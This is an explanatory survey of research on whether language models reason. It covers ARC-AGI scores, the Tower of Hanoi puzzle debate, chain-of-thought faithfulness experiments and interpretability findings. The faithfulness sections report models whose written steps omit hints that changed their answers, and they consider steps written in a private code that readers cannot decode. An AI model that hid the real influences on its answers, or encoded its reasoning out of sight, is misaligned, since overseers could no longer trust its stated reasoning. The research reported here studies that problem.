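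At the prices in ARC Prize's current table, o3 cost $26 per puzzle with six attempts and $4,560 with 1,024. A person would do the work for about $5. These estimates depend heavily on the price list. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*) recorded a cost of $6,677 for six attempts at each of 400 public puzzles. The table now gives $66,772 for the same run.

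Chollet explains in the post that he had thought of a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from text. In this view, the model finds the program that fits the prompt and applies it, but cannot combine several into a new program for a new task, so making models larger would not help much. Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" because it could adapt to new tasks, but he did not consider it a human-level general intelligence, since it still failed some very easy puzzles.

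He guessed that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought while another model judges them. He had long recommended a similar kind of search, so this explanation let him change his mind about the models while keeping most of his theory. But a month later DeepSeek published R1, an ordinary language model given further training, which matched o1 in mathematics without such a search. o3's improvement may also have come mostly from training.

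OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75 percent of ARC's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. o3 could have learned the kinds of rules the puzzles use from this training, though not the answers to the unpublished ones.

### Correct grids from unintended rules

A solver can produce the right grid using a rule the puzzle's designer did not intend. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) therefore asked models to state their rule along with the grid. The study, from Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Members of the team judged by hand whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some other way, or was wrong.

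| Solver | Correct grids (%) | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | about 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | about 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | about 19 |
| People | 73.0 | about 7 |

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them by size and take the second smallest. The rule fits all the examples and gives the right answer, but it depends on which digit happens to stand for which colour.

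The gap between models and people may be smaller than it appears in the table. The team could not classify about 19 percent of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of these were unintended, the figure for people would be about 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true figure could well be above 7 percent. People also saw coloured pictures, so they could not have used shortcuts based on digits. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take such shortcuts if they worked from digits, but reply that others had cited high scores on the digit encoding as evidence of humanlike abstraction.

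Finding an unintended rule that fits every example still takes some inference, but a solver that relies on such a rule may fail when an irrelevant detail changes. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the original ARC puzzles with the ten digits replaced by symbols such as "?" and "&". Its score fell from 77.2 to 63.2 percent in one run and from 80.8 to 67.1 percent in another. So GPT-5.2 depended partly on the familiar digits, but it still solved most of the puzzles without them.

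Accuracy can also understate a model's ability, because a model may identify the rule and still produce the wrong grid. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it stated the intended rule for 40.0 percent of them but produced the right grid for only 29.2 percent.

A larger test also has difficulty separating failures to find the rule from mistakes in applying it. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and tested only models with downloadable weights. The best model got 63.5 percent of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles. This could mean that the models often found rules that worked only for some grids. But a model that always found the right rule and had a 10 percent chance of making a mistake on each grid would get all ten right on only about 35 percent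 of the puzzles.

### Where the later versions stand

Chollet predicted in 2024 that o3 might score below 30 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version in the same format. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 percent on it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Small teams reached similar scores soon afterwards. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of that year's contest scored 91.25 percent with a system that runs offline, up from the previous winner's 24.03 percent.

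ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that have no instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. If a reference player needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model scores

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

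The model is compared with the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If it needs ten times as many actions as that person, it gets 1 percent for the level, so a model can solve a fair number of levels and still get a low score.

Every leading model scored below 1 percent when ARC-AGI-3 launched. Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard test conditions with 81.2 percent.

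Some of the early failures came from those conditions. The official software discarded a model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol with settings that kept the reasoning and summarized older material. The model scored 38.3 percent, compared with 7.8 percent in the official setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a smaller, threefold gain, so the two figures may come from different sets of games. Either way, the official test clearly missed an ability the model already had. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to every user and were not designed for the benchmark. With similar help, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in December, compared with 70.3 percent under standard conditions.

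Other gains may come from practice on similar games. Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. Its improvement over its predecessor was far smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than its predecessor on a Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

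Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted to control how hard a problem was without changing its logic. The Apple researchers chose four puzzles and varied their size:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to change places by sliding and jumping forward.
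- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong.

The Tower of Hanoi caused most of the argument because its solutions grow so quickly. To move $n$ discs, the solver moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the other $n-1$ on top of it. If $T(n)$ is the number of moves,

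$$T(n) = 2\,T(n-1) + 1, \qquad T(1) = 1,$$

which gives $T(n) = 2^n - 1$. Five discs take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's R1 with the ordinary model V3. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did clearly better. On the largest, accuracy fell to about zero for both kinds of model. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but shorter ones near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they were still well below their output limit.

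In one experiment, the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle. The models did no better, and failed at about the same puzzle sizes. Shojaee and colleagues had expected following a method to be much easier than finding one. They concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

### The objections and the reply

Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test itself had caused the collapse. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection is that a full list of moves may not fit within a model's output limit. Each move takes about ten tokens, so the 32,767 moves for 15 discs need roughly 330,000 tokens, while the Claude and DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000. Some models stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer from getting too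 long.

A more serious error was that Apple's River Crossing test included impossible puzzles. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but Apple counted every answer to these cases as a failure.

Shojaee and colleagues then removed these cases and all towers of more than 12 discs. They pointed out that the collapse began at seven or eight discs, where the full list of moves takes only about 1,300 to 2,600 tokens. With eight discs, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 or 50 moves. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. That could explain unfinished lists, but not illegal moves early in a list.

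A small chance of error on each move explains more of the collapse. Suppose a solver makes each move correctly 99.73 percent of the time. By the formula $p^k$ from the section on written steps, it will solve 71 percent of seven-disc puzzles, 50 percent with eight discs, 25 percent with nine and 6 percent with ten. Accuracy falls steeply even though the solver is equally reliable at every move. R1 solved 18.2 percent of its eight-disc puzzles and none with nine. At the same error rate per move, it would solve about 3 percent with nine discs, so it could easily solve none in 25 attempts.

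Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation, that unlucky random word choices caused the collapse, by having R1 always choose the most probable token. The collapse remained, which rules out that explanation, but a model can make mistakes without any randomness. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The model solved a seven-disc tower correctly up to move 22, put disc 5 on top of the smaller disc 3, and continued with invalid moves until its output stated at move 63 that the puzzle was finished, although the full solution takes 127 moves.

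The experiment with the algorithm also fits this explanation. If the models already knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi and failed to carry out the steps, telling them the method would not help. Shojaee and colleagues got the same result with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. However, the algorithm they supplied for it was a search that tries possible moves and backs up from dead ends. Following it by hand would usually take many more steps than the solution, so supplying it may not have made the task easier.

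Errors over long solutions cannot explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all five-disc towers, which take 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. In an example with just two pairs, it misapplied the rules from the start. It rejected legal moves because it missed that an actor's own agent was on the same bank, and later it missed a real violation. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few examples of this puzzle in training.

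### Replications and tests with programs

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each new request from the position reached so far. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs upward. This is good evidence that output length is not the whole cause. But a solver continuing from the middle of a solution must also work out which part of the method comes next, which is easier to keep track of when starting from the beginning.

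The replication's River Crossing results contradicted Apple's overall account. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs, and with a boat for four it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs, which take nearly 200 crossings. Those large puzzles are easier than they look, because two pairs can cross and one pair return repeatedly without separating any actor from their agent. The hardest case had only five pairs and a boat for three, with few valid solutions and no simple pattern to repeat. Solution length is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles.

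Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. So at least one of these models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could state the exact method for a puzzle it had failed in Apple's test. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a model may use a tool without understanding the problem. The objection is reasonable, because writing out a textbook program is weak evidence that a model could have discovered the method. But for the same reason, the Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of discovery, whether the model answers with a program or a list of moves.

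In 2026 OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem, but added that it would be interesting to revisit the results, so his claim does not seem to be based on a rerun of the puzzles. A direct test would be to have a newer model list every move for a tower of 8 to 12 discs without running a program. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is indirect evidence that recent models can sustain long sequences of actions. However, that game shows the player the new position after each move, whereas a model listing moves has to keep track of the discs itself.

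Kambhampati thinks newer models can solve longer problems before they fail, but have not learned the underlying algorithms. Tal Linzen, whose group at New York University found results similar to Apple's, wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Apple's Tower of Hanoi test mostly measured this reliability. A person writing out 1,023 moves by hand would probably make a mistake too, and we would conclude that they had lost their place, not that they could not reason. ARC tests nearly the opposite skill, since its rules are hard to find and usually quick to apply. A model can therefore be good at finding solutions but unable to carry out a long one without an error.

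## Whether the written steps show how the answer was reached

People often take the steps a model writes before its answer as proof that it reasons. The 2022 experiments established that writing steps raises accuracy. It is harder to find out whether the content of the steps matters, and harder still to find out whether they describe the computation that produced the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it describes that computation. A chain can be unfaithful even if every line in it is correct, because the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

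### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can test whether the written steps reflect how a model reached its answer by influencing the answer and checking whether the steps mention the influence. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models solved examples that favoured a particular answer. The models often chose that answer, but their written steps contained other reasons for it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic later found that reasoning models also leave out hints they have used.

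Zaman and Srivastava (*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, 2025) repeated this kind of test on three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers then add "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" before the question and ask again. If the model switches to C, they check whether its written steps mention the professor. In other versions, the hint is a line of computer-readable metadata or a pattern of black squares marking the answers.

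When a hint changed the answer, the steps omitted it at least 80 percent of the time. They almost never mentioned the metadata and black-square hints. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, did somewhat better on one set of questions, with omission rates as low as 65 percent.

These rates are approximate because another language model judged whether the steps mentioned the hint, and it was often wrong. Only 36 percent of the chains it flagged mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31 percent of the chains that did. The false flags and missed mentions largely cancel in the totals. If the error rates were the same across all the chains, the true number of mentions was about a sixth higher than the judge's count.

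Zaman and Srivastava accept that the steps leave things out, but argue that an incomplete account is not necessarily a false one. They had the models write many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains mentions the hint. For Google's Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90 percent with 16 chains. That sounds reassuring, but it takes very little to produce it. If each chain has only a 13 percent chance of mentioning the professor, then

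$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89.$$

Someone who reads a single chain would still miss the hint 87 percent of the time. For the other hints, extra chains made little difference in the small models.

Their other experiment is more informative. They took steps that a model had written under the influence of a hint, without mentioning it, and placed them after the original question with the hint removed. If $x$ is the question, $c$ the steps written without the hint, $c_h$ the steps written with it, and $p$ the probability of the hinted answer, the effect that passes through the steps is the average of

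$$p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

With the professor hint, the influence that passed through the steps was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint changed the steps, and the changed steps made the hinted answer more likely, so the steps were not just a justification added after the model had reached an answer. With the metadata hint, which reveals the answer, most of the influence generally bypassed the steps.

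A chain of thought can therefore help cause an answer and still mislead its reader. Such a chain is at least partly faithful if the test is whether the steps affected the answer. But a reader who wants to know why the model chose C would not learn from it that the model had argued for B until a professor disagreed.

### Cutting and corrupting the steps

Researchers can also change the written steps and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained as a chat assistant. In one question, 30 percent of a population own a TV, and 24 percent of these owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed the 24 in its written steps to 20, the model continued from the altered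 step and got 6 percent. Since 6 percent was not among the options, it chose 4.67 percent.

The researchers ran two versions of this test on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one, they cut the chain short and asked for an answer immediately. In the other, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue. The last two columns of the table show the approximate share of altered chains that led to a different answer, averaged over the places where they made the change.

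| Questions | Correct without steps (%) | Correct with steps (%) | Answer changed by cutting (%) | Answer changed by a mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28 | 43 | 44 | 52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 42 | 43 | 26 | 31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 12 | 21 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 | 84 | 7 | 15 |
| ARC Easy (grade-school science) | 96 | 96 | 2 | 7 |

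On the algebra problems, the steps raised accuracy and the answers depended on them. On the easy science questions, the model usually gave the same answer whatever happened to its steps. On the logic questions, the answers often depended on the steps, even though the steps hardly improved accuracy.

Lanham and colleagues also had a language model reword the first part of each chain without showing it the question. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit did not come from information hidden in the exact wording. When they replaced the steps with rows of dots, the model did no better than without any steps. Wei and colleagues had found the same in 2022. The content of the steps therefore mattered for this model, at least on problems where it used them.

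### The effect of single steps

Reasoning models write far longer chains than the roughly four sentences typical of that experiment. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study from Northeastern University and Berkeley, measured the effect of each step separately in eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters.

They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately after it, and recorded how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, which tests whether the step is needed, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps changed too, which tests whether the step can lead to the answer without their support. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the two changes in probability, the step's score is

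$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_1| + |\Delta_2|\right).$$

Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its True-Thinking Score (TTS) is 0.005 or less, which means that changing the step moves the probability of the answer by half a percentage point or less on average. On problems from MATH, nearly 60 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

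These figures probably overstate how much of the text is useless. The model has to answer right after the step being tested, so an early step in a long solution will get a low score even if every later step builds on it. Zhao and colleagues find that later steps do score higher on average.

They also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave the model the rest. Accuracy barely fell, whereas it dropped quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps. But this tests whether a finished chain still leads to the answer with steps missing, not whether the model needed those steps to write it. If a solution to the baker's problem from the first section contains "6 × 8 = 48" and then "48 − 29 = 19", deleting the multiplication still leaves the answer in the second line.

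Another of their results avoids this problem. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 chains shortened in this way. Its solutions to MATH problems then averaged 488 tokens instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88 percent. Since the model wrote these shorter solutions itself, it must not have needed many of the steps it used to write.

Some steps that looked like checks did not work as checks. The researchers changed the figures in the earlier steps but left a correct check of the result in place. In some cases the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer based on the changed figures. Adjusting the model's internal activity made it follow the check in up to about half of these cases. Phrases such as "let me verify" are therefore weak evidence that the model has verified anything.

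### Training on the wrong steps

It is often unclear whether a step written in ordinary text is correct, so Kambhampati's group used mazes, for which a program can check every step. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained a network with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The network learned to write a log of the moves that A\*, a standard search algorithm, makes when it solves the maze, and then to write the path. The researchers trained a second copy on the same mazes and correct paths, but paired each maze with the log of a different one. A third copy learned to write only the path.

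| Text before the path in training | Mazes solved (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | not given |
| Correct log | 79.9 | 89.6 |
| Log of another maze | 83.3 | 99.5 |

The log of another maze contains nothing about the maze being solved, so its content cannot explain why the network did so much better than the one with no log. On a second type of maze, with walls placed at random, networks trained on irrelevant logs did even better, solving 89.1 percent, compared with 56.2 percent for those trained on correct logs. When the researchers mixed correct and irrelevant logs, accuracy dipped and then recovered as the irrelevant ones became the majority. They suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than a meaningful one.

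This is strong evidence that steps can help even if their content is useless, but it does not show that the content is useless in models like R1. The maze network had seen only irrelevant logs in training, which favored learning to ignore their content. Lanham and colleagues' model had learned from ordinary text, in which the working is usually related to the answer, and a wrong figure in its steps could lead it to a wrong answer. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained an existing model, Qwen3 8B, on the three kinds of data and report largely similar results, but there too the irrelevant steps came from special training.

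They also found that a network trained on correct logs sometimes wrote a faulty log but still found a correct path. On the main test, 97.7 percent of the correct paths came with a flawless log. In a separate experiment on mazes harder than those in training, the share fell to 51.8 percent. They concluded that the network had learned the style of the algorithm but not its mechanism.

A single wrong entry makes the whole log count as invalid, so the drop is weaker evidence than it seems that the network does not rely on its log. The logs for the hardest mazes contain more than 4,000 tokens, or about 850 entries. By the formula $p^k$ from the section on written steps, a network that gets each entry right 99.92 percent of the time would write a flawless log only about half the time. Such a network could be relying on its log and occasionally making an error that does not affect the path.

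### Dots in place of steps

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) shows that meaningless steps, like irrelevant ones, can help on at least one task. In this task, the network must decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits in each position add up to a number ending in 0. The list 01, 10, 73, 27 does, because the first digits of the last three numbers add up to 10 (1 + 7 + 2), and so do their second digits (0 + 3 + 7).

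The network had only 34 million parameters and four layers. With lists of twelve three-digit numbers, it scored 66 percent when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing on this test, and 100 percent when a long row of dots came before the answer.

The dots carry no information, but the network runs its layers at every dot, so it can work on a different part of the problem at each one. To confirm this, Pfau and colleagues froze the trained network except for its last attention layer, which they retrained to answer after fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98 percent when the network had 60 percent of them. The network's activity at the dots therefore contained results it needed for the answer.

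In this case the visible text doesn't show the computation, but intermediate results still contribute to the answer. This satisfies the third claim in the first section, that the model computes intermediate results that cause its answer. An uninformative or unfaithful chain is therefore not evidence that the model did not reason, but researchers have to look for the reasoning outside the text.

The network needed particular training to use the dots. Half of its ten million examples contained dots, and the other half contained written steps that added the numbers in pairs. These additions do not depend on one another, so the network can do them all at once. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, it did no better than without them. The dots also did not help when the written steps depended on the results of earlier ones, as steps in human working usually do.

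Dots cannot replace that kind of working, because they let the network do more operations in parallel but, unlike written results, don't let it do more one after another. This may be why ordinary models gained nothing from dots. Pfau and colleagues cite tests of Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, both from 2023, in which dots made no difference on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. They warn that larger models might behave differently.

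### Thoughts, prompts or stored results

In *Position*, a paper presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop calling a model's written steps thoughts or reasoning. DeepSeek had pointed to an "aha moment" in R1's training, when the model began to interrupt itself as if it had realized something. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person may say "aha" because of a sudden change of mind, whereas the network's next pass differs from the last only by one more word in its input. This is a good reason not to take the word at face value, but something in the network's activity made "aha" probable at that point, so the word could still reflect a change in the computation.

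Their practical worry is that the written steps can lead people to trust wrong answers. In an experiment by members of the group, people who saw a model's steps, or a summary of them, were more likely to accept its answer, whether or not it was right. The group also found that the length of the steps is a poor guide to effort. A network trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long logs for a grid with no walls between the start and the goal.

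They suggest thinking of the steps as additions to the prompt that the model has learned to make. If $T$ is the task and $A$ the added text, all that matters is that

$$P(\text{correct} \mid T + A) > P(\text{correct} \mid T).$$

Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that writing the steps is like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the words barely matter. But the inequality holds for any helpful text, whether it is "abracadabra" or "6 × 8 = 48". Calling the steps a prompt therefore leaves open whether they help by triggering a memory or by supplying a result that the model then uses.

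Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that a model's tokens are stored results it uses to continue, not an explanation of its reasoning. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would write down whatever you needed in order to continue, perhaps in abbreviations nobody else could follow, and much of your thinking would go unwritten.

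Their main example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and follow the rule

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0 = 1.$$

To get 42, a program needs all the earlier numbers: 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42. But a list of those numbers doesn't include the rule. The program could even add 10 to each number when storing it and subtract 10 when reading it, so that the list became 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. A reader would mistake these for the actual numbers, although the program would still work perfectly.

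If a model wrote its steps in a private code, they could be essential to its answer without explaining it to a reader. The experiments by Lanham and colleagues are evidence against such a code in the model they tested, since rewording the steps did little harm and changing a percentage had the effect a human reader would expect. Results stored in the steps can also be informative without fully explaining the answer. Someone who sees 48 in a solution to the baker's problem learns which quantity the model calculated, but not how it multiplied.

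Training could change how faithfully a model's written steps reflect its reasoning. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages faithful steps. Users of the leading commercial models also have a harder time checking the steps, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show the raw chains of thought.

### Problems too hard to solve without steps

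Defenders of written steps as evidence reply that most faithfulness tests use questions the model could answer without writing any steps. When a problem needs more consecutive operations than fit in one forward pass, the model has to write down its intermediate results. This is one reason Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to evaluate the steps as well as the answer.

The results of Lanham and colleagues fit this reply. Their model relied most on its steps for the algebra and logic questions, the ones it answered worst without steps. To vary difficulty more directly, they had models of several sizes add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, with and without steps. The steps changed the answer more often when the sum was harder and when the model was smaller. On seven of the eight sets of multiple-choice questions, the steps also changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than those of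 a 175-billion-parameter model. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) similarly reports that steps are more faithful in languages with less training text.

One weakness of this evidence is that the comparison partly measures accuracy. A model that gets 95 percent of its sums right both with and without steps must give the same answer both ways at least 90 percent of the time, even if it relies fully on its steps when it writes them. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) adds that the finding about model size came from one family of models.

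The evidence that the written steps show how the answer was reached is stronger for hard problems than for easy ones. If a model usually fails without steps and succeeds with them, and a wrong figure in the steps produces the corresponding wrong answer, the model must be using information in the steps. The steps can still leave out other influences on the answer, such as a professor's opinion.

The experiment with dots also shows that a problem can be hard without forcing a model to write informative steps. The small network couldn't immediately find three numbers that add up to zero, but it could do so while writing only a row of dots, because the parts of the problem were independent. A model with a fixed number of layers has to write something informative only when the steps depend on one another and there are too many to do silently. That limit varies between models, so a larger model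 may silently do a sum that a smaller one has to write out.

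## What has been found inside the network

The third claim in the first section was that intermediate results cause the answer. The most direct evidence on this comes from experiments in which researchers find an intermediate result in the network's activity, change it, and see what the model then writes.

They often look for it with a probe. A researcher records the activity of one layer, a long list of numbers $h$, while the network reads many texts. The researcher then fits a simple formula that predicts some property of the text from those numbers, such as whether it is about Texas:

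$$P(\text{Texas} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the fitted values. If the formula works on new texts, the activity contains the information, but the network may not use it. To check whether it does, the researcher has to change the activity, for example by removing the pattern for Texas and adding the one for California, and let the rest of the network run.

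### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or it might simply have learned to associate Dallas with Austin.

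Lindsey and colleagues consider single neurons hard to interpret because most serve several unrelated purposes. They therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of the first using 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a word, a rhyme or a US state. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened which others. In the Dallas example, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These, together with features for naming a capital, activated features that made "Austin" more probable. A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active.

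This diagram describes the imitation, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and Claude answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Claude answer with something other than a capital. The researchers also replaced the Texas features with the California features that were active in the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. Claude then answered "Sacramento", although the text still said Dallas.

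A memorized link between Dallas and Austin cannot produce "Sacramento", so the model's answer to this question depended on an intermediate result. But the example shows little about how common such computations are. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases, which they call "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in some contexts. Even in these cases, the method's imitation of the model is imperfect, and it takes the attention layers, which move information between words, as given.

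### How often the second step works

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Sohee Yang and colleagues had looked for the same two steps in Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, using more than 45,000 prompts. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", for which the intermediate result is Stevie Wonder. For the first step, they checked whether the description of the singer strengthened the network's internal trace of his name, and for the second, whether strengthening that trace brought the model's answer closer to the one it gave when the prompt named Stevie Wonder.

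For some kinds of question, signs of both steps appeared in more than 80 percent of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was substantial for the first step and only moderate for the second. Larger models did better at the first step but not at the second.

In a follow-up later that year, Yang and colleagues tried to exclude questions whose subject and answer appear together in training text, since a model could answer those by association. When the intermediate result was a country, the best models combined two facts they knew in about 80 percent of cases, but when it was a year, they did so in only about 5 percent. The Dallas question may therefore be unusually easy, since its intermediate result is a state.

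The order of the layers may explain many of the failures. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Eden Biran and colleagues found that networks usually identify the intermediate result in early layers and look up the second fact in later ones. If the first step finishes too late, the layers that could have supplied the second fact have already run. To test this, the researchers copied activity from a later layer back into an earlier one. For up to 66 percent of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one copy produced the right answer. That figure is generous because they tried many pairs of layers and needed the answer key to know which copy had worked. Still, a model that succeeds after such a copy already had both facts and had failed only to combine them.

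Newer models answer more of these questions. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026) tests models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. When models had to answer immediately, GPT-4 got about 10 percent of the two-step questions right and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent. Gemini also got 34 percent of the three-step questions right, but no model did much better than chance with four steps. Few texts connect Tesla's age with radon, so the models are unlikely to have memorized the answers. Greenblatt measured only the answers and did not look inside the networks for intermediate steps such as Tesla's age.

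### Plans that come before the words

Claude appears to plan rhymes ahead, even though it produces one token at a time. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line. They asked for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

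When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude tended to write a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and Claude ended its line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In the rabbit couplet, the same change had no effect at any other position they tried, so the plan was represented at the line break. The plan also influenced words before the rhyme, such as "like".

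They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Claude does not always plan, or their features do not cover every word it might plan.

The activity at the line break depends only on the text up to that point, so later passes can use the plan by recomputing it or reading a stored copy, even though the plan appears nowhere in the poem. This is consistent with Levy and colleagues' point that the text is all a model carries from one pass to the next.

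Tian Ye and colleagues found a different kind of planning in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* (2024). They trained a network about the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on computer-generated school math problems. Each problem stated, in random order, how several quantities, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, depended on one another. Some of the quantities were irrelevant to the question. All arithmetic was modulo 23, which kept the numbers small. The problems had billions of possible solution patterns, far too many for the network to memorize.

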